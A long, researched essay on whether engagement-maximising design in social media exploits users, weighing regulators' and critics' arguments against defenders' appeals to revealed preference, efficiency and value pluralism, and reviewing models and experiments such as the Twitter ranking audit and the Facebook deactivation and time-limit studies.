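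A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used a product and resets to zero if they miss one. Missing a day after 200 feels much worse than after three, although that day's use is worth no more. On Snapchat, two friends share a streak, so if one stops, both lose it. Visible like counts play on the desire for approval by turning other people's reactions into a score that everyone can see and compare, which gives a person who has just posted a reason to keep checking it.

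All of these features can also be useful. Someone looking for a photograph may prefer an endless page, and many language learners like their streaks. *ADDICT Study Examines Addictive Design Strategies on Social Media*, from the Austrian research institute IHS, rates 44 of 55 design elements on TikTok and 40 of 55 on Instagram as high-risk. These counts show that such features are common, but they don't measure their effects on users.

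### Is "addictive" the right word?

European regulators have largely adopted the critics' account. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke EU law, partly because infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram in July. Two proposals from the autumn, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

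On the day it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission published *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. The review describes addictive design as aimed at captivating attention and maximising engagement, and examines the business model that rewards it, its common features and the psychology that makes them effective. Its summary is more cautious about the consequences, referring to problematic uses that "might result" and "potential risks" to wellbeing, and acknowledges gaps in the evidence and points of debate.

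Much of the uncertainty is about whether design features lead to disorders. In *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, Flayelle et al. note that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases recognises gaming disorder, while other online behaviours are only candidates. They call research on how design affects self-control "important but underdeveloped". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that opposes the EU's plans, says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

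Richards and Hartzog argue that platforms differ from books and television because a platform builds a separate environment for each person and changes it many times a day in response to what that person does. A novel can't change when its reader is about to put it down. This difference is real, but it shows only that platforms have more power to hold people's attention, not that they use that power to cause addiction.

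In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) objects that regulators blame autoplay, scrolling and notifications for compulsive use while playing down personal, social and economic causes. If a lonely teenager scrolls until 2 a.m. because nobody is around to talk to, removing autoplay may not help much. Loneliness and autoplay could both contribute, though, and the firm is responsible only for autoplay.

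Another approach is to ask users. Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025), in *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*, examine how users in Germany think such designs influence their behaviour, and how this relates to addictive use. But a feature that adds 1% to viewing time would be worth a lot to a platform and hard for any user to notice. An A/B test can detect an effect of that size, but a survey of users' impressions probably can't.

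The critics may not need the word "addiction" to make their case. The viewer in the present-bias example has no disorder but still loses an hour of sleep they had planned to get.

### What a profit motive leaves unproved

To show that a firm knowingly exploits its users, critics have to show that a feature works by bypassing what people would choose on reflection, that it leaves them worse off, and that the firm knew this or deliberately avoided finding out. Profiting from a product that people find hard to resist is not enough, because bakers and novelists do that too.

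An A/B test alone doesn't show that a feature exploits users. If autoplay adds three minutes of viewing a day, it may have saved people the trouble of pressing a button, or it may have kept them up when they meant to stop. The firm could find out more by offering an obvious off switch and seeing who uses it, by checking whether the extra minutes come after midnight, or by asking people a week later whether they were glad of them. Only firms that collect this sort of evidence can measure exploitation. A firm that has evidence of exploitation and keeps the feature unchanged is much harder to defend than one that only knows that viewing time went up.

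In *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, Spain's data protection and competition authorities (AEPD and CNMC) are instead concerned that engagement becomes the objective, not that platforms are engaging. This is easier to prove, since firms write their objectives down. But it also comes close to treating the profit motive as the offence, because almost any service funded by advertising has engagement among its objectives.

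Richards and Hartzog focus on how organisations behave. They accept that engagement is often good, as when someone loses themselves in a film or an app helps them save money. They propose that it becomes wrongful when an organisation uses data or design to influence people's participation in an unfair, deceptive or abusive way, whether through open pressure or hidden manipulation.

They admit that existing US consumer law does not fit well. A deception case requires a material misrepresentation, and an app that openly encourages people to keep watching may not have made one. In an unfairness case, the firm can argue that the benefits of a free service outweigh the injury. They see more promise in laws against "abusive" practices, meaning those that interfere with people's ability to make rational decisions.

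Some legal claims require no proof of intent. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms, and negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Act would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then protect a person's decision to keep scrolling much as it protects a decision to buy. A firm could break either kind of law even if nobody there meant to exploit people.

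### Does lasting satisfaction pay?

Defenders of the firms reply that exploitation is bad business. The video app's income depends on both how many users it has and how long they watch. If it raises the average user's viewing time by 10% but drives away more than about 9% of its users, its income falls. Advertisers want sales, and someone scrolling absent-mindedly may not buy much. Subscribers pay the same whether they watch for five hours a month or fifty, so a subscription service needs them to feel each month that it was worth the price.

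This reply partly answers the claim that firms will do anything for another minute of users' time, and it gives firms a reason to run long tests. But it assumes that dissatisfied people leave. Critics answer that many stay because their friends, colleagues or customers are on the platform, as Griffith argued about messaging apps. Someone who regrets an hour of scrolling every night but returns every evening reliably brings in advertising income. The app in the example would gain overall if it lost 5% of its users and annoyed half of the rest.

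Firms that charge subscriptions aren't paid directly for each extra minute of use, but they can still have reasons to want it. People who use a service out of habit may be less likely to cancel, so a firm may come to treat hours watched as a proxy for renewals. The European Parliament (2023) noted that subscription services may also have addictive features. It added that some successful services don't depend on extending the time people spend, and that commercial success and ethical design are compatible. If so, critics can't assume that competition always punishes restraint, which also makes it harder for a firm to plead that competition left it no choice.

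## The case that metrics serve people and that the real conflict is between values

Defenders of technology firms, and some others who doubt the critics, argue that a metric such as viewing time is a decent record of what people want, that efficiency is itself a moral good, and that what critics call displacement is often one human value losing to another. Some also think the critics have too readily believed the industry's own marketing.

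### Use as evidence of what people want

In *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, complained that critics such as Zuboff portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". His main point was that users also shape their feeds by choosing their friends, the pages they follow and the posts they click on. He added that personalised advertising lets billions of people use social media for free and gives small businesses tools that only large companies used to have.

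Nick Clegg didn't dismiss the critics altogether. He wrote that firms should give people more control and that elected institutions should write new rules for the internet. City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* reports that Facebook began letting users switch to a chronological feed at the same time.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a simpler version of this argument in February 2026 while testifying at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. He said his "basic assumption" was that if something is valuable, people will use it more (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). According to the Daily Journal, he also called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

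Zuckerberg was appealing to revealed preference, an approach that dates from 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying what people choose instead of what they feel. Choices can be better evidence than survey answers because people give up their time to watch something but give up nothing by saying they want to. Someone can easily tell a survey that they want documentaries and then watch cooking contests all evening. Another advantage is that the method treats people as the best judges of their own lives, which they often are.

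At the trial, Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, asked whether addiction also makes people use a product more. Zuckerberg said he was "not sure what to say to that" and didn't think it applied. But if value and compulsion both raise viewing time, we can't tell from a rise in viewing time which of them caused it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had accepted earlier in the trial that some people spend more time on the app than they feel good about. Scripps News quotes him as saying this "definitely happens".

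Matthew Yglesias argues in the newsletter Slow Boring that in such cases people's stated preference is the authentic one and the lapse is self-deception. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who found friends' posts on Instagram boring compared with its short videos but felt a bit guilty about watching the videos. Guilt isn't conclusive evidence of what someone really prefers, since people also feel guilty about harmless pleasures. Still, a person can have two conflicting preferences about how to spend an hour, and viewing time measures only the one they acted on.

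A choice also reveals a preference only among the options that people had and knew about. Someone who taps the third video prefers it to the first two and to putting the phone down. They may never have seen the same videos in a different order, so the tap can't show that they prefer this ranking to another. They also can't account for effects they don't know about, such as what late viewing does to their sleep. Tech Policy Press published a reply to Clegg that calls his "empowered user" a myth for this sort of reason. Economists have tried to avoid some of these problems by offering people money to give up Facebook, which at least makes them compare life with and without it.

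Even a perfectly informed choice reveals nothing about its effects on anyone else. The neighbour in the false rumour didn't choose the video.

### The charge of paternalism

If viewing time is poor evidence of what people really want, somebody has to decide what they want, and defenders of the firms ask why it should be the critics. A nurse who finishes a shift at eleven might unwind by watching videos until one. In the firm's data, she looks the same as a viewer who meant to go to bed earlier. A designer who stops the feed at midnight helps that viewer but spoils the nurse's evening.

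Yglesias contrasts TikTok's recommendations with his ideal, the advice of a teacher who suggested a three-volume history of government, believing it would help him become a better version of himself. He still remembers the book decades later. But the teacher knew him, and he was free to ignore the advice. The danger is that a company trying to improve two billion strangers would be applying its staff's idea of a better person. John Reith, who ran the BBC in its early years, openly wanted to give listeners something better than they asked for. When he kept Sunday programmes solemn in the 1930s, many listeners tuned in to Radio Luxembourg instead.

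This is a strong objection to replacing people's choices with an expert's, but a weaker defence of the designs firms already use, because those steer people too. Ortutay (2026) notes that people are far more likely to use a feature if it is on by default than if they have to turn it on themselves. A firm therefore influences the nurse and the late-night viewer whether it ships autoplay on or off. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the general point in *Nudge* (2008) that somebody has to pick the default, and whatever they pick will affect what people do.

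Firms can avoid much of the problem by asking users what they want. Suppose the app let people decide in the afternoon when to stop using it that night, and made the limit slightly awkward to change at night. The nurse would choose one o'clock or no limit, and the firm wouldn't have to decide what is good for her.

A firm that restricts one person to protect another, as when it removes the rumour about the neighbour, isn't being paternalistic. Most people accept some paternalism towards children, which may be one reason so many of the court cases concern them.

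### Efficiency as a moral good

A hospital with £1 million for hip operations that cost £5,000 each can treat 200 people. If better scheduling cuts the cost to £4,000 each, it can treat 250. Without the change, the other 50 would have stayed in pain, and nobody would have called them victims of waste because nobody would have known who they were. People who object to efficiency in the name of human values can easily forget such patients.

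The philosopher Joseph Heath bases his theory of business ethics on efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Until a market reaches that point, some changes would help at least one person and hurt no one. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) quotes Heath's argument that such "win–win transformations" are less divisive than redistribution, in which somebody has to lose. Heath holds that firms are entitled to pursue profit because doing so brings about efficient outcomes in an ideal competitive market.

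The entitlement comes with conditions that are awkward for some technology firms. Markets fail when, for example, sellers know something that buyers don't or a deal harms outsiders, and Heath says managers have a duty not to exploit these failures. In his view, they should compete only on price and quality and harm other people as little as they can. A platform exploits its users' ignorance if it hides the fact that a feature keeps them up at night, and it harms an outsider if it earns money from the rumour about the neighbour. Firms that do either are acting wrongly by the same standard Heath uses to defend profit.

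Self-control is harder to reconcile with the ideal market, which requires each person to rank the options consistently. The late-night viewer ranks sleep above videos in the afternoon but reverses that ranking at 11 p.m. Somebody has to decide which ranking counts before anyone can say which outcome is efficient.

Endörfer and Larue think efficiency is not enough even in a perfect market. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses and Ann starves, while Bob, who grows blue apples, prospers. No market failure has occurred, and the new outcome is as efficient as the old. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) accepts that satisfying consumers' preferences is an ethical good, but objects that Heath plays down non-economic values.

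The American economist Arthur Okun also valued efficiency, but stressed that pursuing it creates inequality. In *Rights and Dollars*, a chapter of a 1975 book, Okun (2016) defined efficiency as "getting the most out of a given input" and counted human effort among the inputs. Warehouse packers who raise their hourly rate by skipping breaks have put in more effort to pack more items, so their efficiency may not have risen. Anyone who cares about efficiency therefore has a reason to distrust items per hour as a measure of it.

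Okun admitted that his idea of efficiency depends on treating people's choices as "reasonably rational". He acknowledged the question of whether more whiskey and cigarettes make people better off, but declined to go into it. He had less trust in people's choices about work. He interpreted safety laws as a declaration that anyone who takes an extremely risky job must be acting out of desperation. On that view, an employer can't defend such a job by saying that somebody accepted it. Most warehouse jobs are not extremely risky, but where other work is scarce, the wage that packers accept is weak evidence that they are content with the pace.

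### When values conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed that people's deepest values, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, are all genuine but cannot all be fully achieved together. He also thought that no common scale can settle every conflict among them. "We are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss," he wrote in "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988).

Many design choices in online products involve a conflict between values. A setting that lets strangers message a teenager may help a gay teenager in a small town find friends, but it also helps adults who prey on teenagers. Rules against insults make a forum more civil but silence some people who have something to say. When Lanier questioned Mosseri about Instagram filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery, Mosseri answered that the company was trying "to be as safe as possible but also censor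 as little as possible".

Age checks create a conflict between safety and privacy. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, which had accused it, among other things, of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement also requires Meta to introduce "robust" age assurance. To identify children under 13, a platform has to learn something about every user's age, whether from an identity document, a face scan or past behaviour. The states had good reasons to want both safety and privacy, but providing one makes it harder to provide the other.

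If Berlin is right, any design will favour some values over others, and critics may be using "displacement" to mean only a choice they would have made differently. However, a firm that blames a conflict of values has to show that the conflict exists. These invented figures compare the yearly results, per 1,000 teenagers, of four rules about who can message a teenager.

| Who can send messages | New friendships | Harmful contacts |
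|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 100 | 20 |
| People of a similar age | 100 | 6 |
| Friends of friends | 60 | 2 |
| Existing contacts | 10 | 1 |

A firm that lets anyone message teenagers can't defend this by saying that safety conflicts with connection, because limiting messages to people of a similar age would let teenagers make as many friends with far fewer harmful contacts. Limiting messages to friends of friends would prevent four more harmful contacts but also prevent 40 friendships, and reasonable people will disagree about whether to do that. However, matching people by age requires checking their ages, which reduces privacy, and the table doesn't include privacy.

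Berlin's argument also doesn't justify a choice that nobody made. A team that keeps whatever raises viewing time hasn't thought about sleep, so it hasn't decided that entertainment matters more. Okun wanted people to state their tradeoffs openly, and Equitable Growth's *Today's big U.S. economic trade-off isn't equality or efficiency* quotes his closing plea for everyone to "face up to" the tradeoff between equality and efficiency.

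Okun also offered a way to decide how much efficiency to give up for equality, which The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* revisits. In his example, a tax on rich families helps poor ones, but the money is carried in a leaky bucket because administration and weaker incentives to work waste some of it. He asked how much could leak before you would call off the transfer. His own answer for this example was 60%. Somebody else might say 10%, and the two could then argue about their reasons. A platform's managers could similarly decide how many minutes of viewing they would give up to spare one teenager a sleepless night.

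Volichenko, a former Meta employee quoted by Ortutay, said he and his colleagues didn't get approval to switch a feature on by default because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products. This is one man's account, but if it is accurate, Meta weighed the feature against its metrics. That amounts to weighing two human values only if longer and more frequent use is good for users, which the defenders did not establish in their first argument.

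Pluralism even counts against relying on a single metric, because if values have no common scale, no one number can represent them all. Okun made this point about national income, writing that social welfare "is a vector and cannot be adequately described by a scalar", meaning that it takes a list of numbers to describe. A feed has to put one post above another, so X can't avoid deciding how many likes a predicted report should outweigh. But somebody should be able to defend that judgement, and the fact that the weights did best in an A/B test is a weak defence.

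Berlin also thought that some choices are better than others. In the same essay he wrote that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. A firm that followed him would deal with the worst harms first, even if they affected very few people, and it wouldn't find those people by looking at average viewing time.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, thinks many critics believe technology companies' claims that they can predict and steer behaviour, and repeat those claims as warnings. In a 2021 essay he called this "criti-hype", criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Clegg had a similar complaint about the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, in which engineers in an imaginary control room turn dials to manipulate a teenage boy.

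Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links Vinsel's idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's remark that Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". A firm that lives on advertising has a strong incentive to exaggerate its influence over people, so critics who treat its sales pitch as evidence are relying on a biased source. Its denials in court deserve no more trust, because there it has a strong incentive to play down that influence.

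Vinsel also complained in 2024 that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now. Critical Studies of Education & Technology summarises this complaint in *Start Where the Pain Is*.

This is a serious problem for the claim that platforms control what people think, but much less of a problem for the claim that they take up more of people's time than people would like. Holding someone's attention is easier than changing their mind, and a firm can measure it directly. The argument from Goodhart's law doesn't depend on powerful technology. A notification that raises average viewing from 30 minutes a day to 30.3 has little effect on the average user, but if 500 million people use the app, it adds 2.5 million hours of viewing a day. These users aren't powerless, but some still lose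 time they would rather have spent sleeping.

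## Whether people want what they engage with

Even a firm that only wants to make its users happy can mistake compulsion for value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a firm mathematically. The platform in the model can't observe how users feel, so it assumes that longer visits mean happier users, much as Zuckerberg did in court.

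Like Cooper and Arnao, they describe a host who refills a bowl of potato chips, but they add that the host would have done nothing wrong by refilling a bowl of salad. An empty bowl looks the same in both cases, so the host has to know what was in it.

### A user with two selves

In the model, a user watches videos one at a time, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the video on the screen. If that video appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its wishes as what the user really wants.

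Four numbers describe the situation:

- **Value (v)** is what an average video is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the user could have got from doing something else in that time.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user watches another one automatically.

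A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per video, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. If q is 0.8, that makes five. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which is worth nothing and costs W. Adding the two phases together gives:

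videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising q makes visits longer and better, provided v is above W, while raising p makes them longer and worse. In an example with invented numbers, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Version of the app | q | p | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting videos | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
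| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

In an A/B test, visits would grow from five videos to eight whether the new videos were more interesting or more moreish. The team would be equally pleased with either result, although the more interesting videos raise the user's benefit by 60% and the more moreish ones cut it by 60%.

If the team raises p to 0.85, a visit would do the user more harm than good, so the reflective self stops opening the app and viewing drops from about ten videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They also prove that, when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. If a visit still had some net benefit, the platform could make the videos slightly more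 moreish and keep the user longer.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping videos are often more enjoyable. Suppose that in the same app every increase of 0.1 in p also raises v by 0.08. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens visits from five videos to six and raises the net benefit from 5 to 6. As p rises further, visits keep getting longer but the net benefit falls, reaching zero just below p = 0.9, where the user watches more than 13 videos.

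The model supports the critics less than it may seem to. In the model, a user who keeps opening the app must expect to gain something from it, so even the moreish version leaves them better off than having no app, though worse off than having a better one. To show that an app does its regular users net harm, critics need something the model leaves out, such as habits that build up over time or the fear of being the only one who has left. The model also assumes that the reflective self is right, which someone would reject if they thought Ben Thompson's guilt about Instagram videos wasn't evidence of what he really wants.

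Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that behavioural data reflect people's impulses more than their considered choices, because quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict. Lerman offers no new data for this, but cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose from a list of songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site and had little to do with its quality, so downloads partly reflected which songs happened to be near the top of the list.

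### What it costs to retrain a feed

Users can try to teach an algorithm their preferences by ignoring recommendations they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much patience this takes. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. Once the singer comes on, they listen for a long time, so an algorithm that maximises listening will keep recommending the singer. The user can change this by skipping the singer's songs, but each skip gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

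Suppose calm music is worth 10 to this user and the singer is worth 8, and most other listeners prefer the singer. Refusing the singer benefits the user only if they plan more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. A user who plans less far ahead does better by accepting the singer, and the algorithm in effect trains the user. If the singer were worth 9.5, the user would have to plan more than 20 recommendations ahead, and would also gain less by refusing.

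A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it subtracts 1 from the value the user gets, and the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, the necessary horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. A user who presses the button can still listen to some of the singer's songs instead of having to refuse them all. X's "not interested" button, which has a large negative weight, could work this way. But Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm understands their strategy, so real users may find it harder.

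### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In the models, users can engage with content they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this happened on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

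Each user then rated all these tweets in random order. They judged what the author was feeling, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political and, if so, whether it was hostile to the political side they opposed. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the chronological tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, the comparison shows what the algorithm added to those choices.

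The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| What users rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
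| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, authors' anger rose by 0.75. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its algorithms partly on whether people came back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more of the other three emotions in the survey, including anger.

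The last two rows are the most relevant to what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, yet the political tweets the algorithm chose were ones people wanted less. For tweets as a whole, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The study therefore supports criticism of how Twitter ranked political tweets, but it doesn't prove that people disliked the ranked feed.

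Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Asking people what they want may therefore give them more of what they already agree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. Both versions drew on only those 20 or so tweets per person, whereas a platform has thousands to choose from.

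The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single point in time. Twitter, now X, has changed its algorithm many times since then, so the results don't measure how much anger the feed contains today.

### Later audits of X

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports on 243 users who spent one week on the ranked feed and one on the chronological feed, in random order. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was of higher quality and engagement was higher too. The researchers had expected ranking for engagement to reduce quality. The result is compatible with the earlier audit, since somebody can post a good newspaper article with an angry comment, but it counts against the idea that ranking for engagement makes everything worse.

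The study of 715 X users, which used feeds from autumn 2024, found that the algorithm boosted posts at odds with users' personal values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. Users' likes and reposts fitted their values well, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies tended slightly towards posts that clashed with their values.

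People may be replying to posts because they object to them. In 2023 Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so an algorithm like that could easily show people more of the posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on what people liked or replied to came from only 149 participants. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the algorithm fitted Republicans' values very slightly. By August 2026 X had reduced the ratio to ten to one. If the explanation is right, the change should have made the feed fit users' values better, other things being equal.

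### Do people just give respectable answers?

Survey respondents face no consequences for misreporting their preferences, so someone might enjoy an insult aimed at a politician they dislike and still tell a researcher that they'd rather not see such things, because that is what a decent person would say. If so, stated preferences differ from revealed ones because people report what sounds respectable rather than what they like.

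Some studies are more open to this objection than others. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built an ideal news feed for an imaginary person. They favoured accuracy and diversity and judged the result more satisfying and of higher quality. But people may recommend things they wouldn't choose for themselves, and nobody checked whether the participants would read such a feed.

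The Twitter users' answers are harder to dismiss as an attempt to look respectable, because they rejected attacks on their opponents less readily than attacks on their own side. If they had only wanted to look respectable, they should have rejected both equally. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can keep more users coming back. This would be odd if people answered only to look respectable. Such surveys clearly contain some information about what people want, but a person who says "no" to a tweet might be mildly bored by it or might hate it, and the answer doesn't show which.

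### What people would have to be paid to leave

Economists put money at stake to give people a reason to answer accurately. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which people bid the amount they would need to be paid to give up Facebook. In a simple version, the lowest bidder leaves Facebook and receives the second-lowest bid. If three people bid $40, $60 and $90, the $40 bidder leaves and gets $60. Bidding $50 wouldn't have raised that payment, and bidding $70 would have lost them a payment they would have accepted, so each person does best to bid the lowest amount they would actually take.

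In a study published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked people whether they would give up free services for fixed sums of money. They estimated that half would go a year without search engines for about $17,500, email for $8,400, online video for $1,170 and social media for $320. Those choices were hypothetical, but in a separate experiment some participants actually had to give up Facebook to get the money. The median price for a month was $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. At $48 a month, Facebook alone would be worth more over a year than the $320 for all social media, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that people get a lot from free services.

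But a heavy smoker would also want a lot of money to give up cigarettes for a month. People who ask a high price to give up a product want to go on using it, but they may wish they didn't want to.

### Paying to be stopped

One way to test whether people want what they engage with is to let them restrict their own future use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be removed immediately.

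Of these people, 78% set limits that restricted their use and still had them in place at the end, though nobody paid them to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature, which someone content with their screen time would have no reason to do. These choices are also revealed preferences, but they show what people want when they plan ahead, like the viewer who decides in the afternoon to stop at eleven.

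Allcott and colleagues walked participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so some may have set them just to be helpful. They point out that people kept the limits for weeks, and that those who used them more also tended to show other signs of wanting help with self-control. They accept that offering the feature without this guidance would probably have had a smaller effect.

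The experiment also tested whether using the apps is habit-forming. For three weeks the researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes lower. Cutting back on these apps apparently makes people want them less later.

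Habit makes lapses of self-control worse, because an extra half hour tonight also slightly increases tomorrow's use. Allcott and colleagues combined habit and self-control problems in an economic model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, though most of the alternatives they tried gave a larger reduction.

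On this estimate, people want roughly two-thirds of their use and would rather do without the rest. But people vary widely. In *Digital addiction*, a policy paper that returns to the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

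Allcott and colleagues estimate that this overuse costs $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for American social media users. They compare this with estimates that each large platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The apps may therefore be well worth having even if they take up hours that people wish they had spent on something else.

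The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were using screens more, and before short videos filled many feeds. The participants had answered adverts on Facebook and Instagram, so they weren't typical of Americans. Reweighting the sample to match the US population more closely made the estimated self-control problem larger.

### What happens when people leave

If people use technology more than they want to, they might be happier using it less. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested this before the 2018 US midterm elections by paying a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In their 2020 paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, they reported that deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile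 to about the 54th. Allcott and colleagues note that paying people to use their phones less had the same effect in the 2020 experiment, and that this effect is roughly 25% to 40% as large as that of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy.

People who had been off Facebook for a few weeks also used it less after the experiment and asked for less money to give it up again. The auction prices therefore seem to depend partly on habit, which is a problem for treating them as the true value of the service.

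A much larger pair of experiments, published in 2025, found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and a team that included Meta researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and compared them with people who left for one week. About 35,000 users took part. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. An effect of 0.05 moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

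These gains are modest, but they count against the defenders' view. People asked to be paid to leave, and if their use simply reflected what makes their lives go well, leaving should have made them feel worse. The studies have limits. They didn't include people who would never leave for the money on offer, and the weeks before an American election may be an unusually good time to avoid social media. Participants also knew that they had left, and may have expected to feel better.

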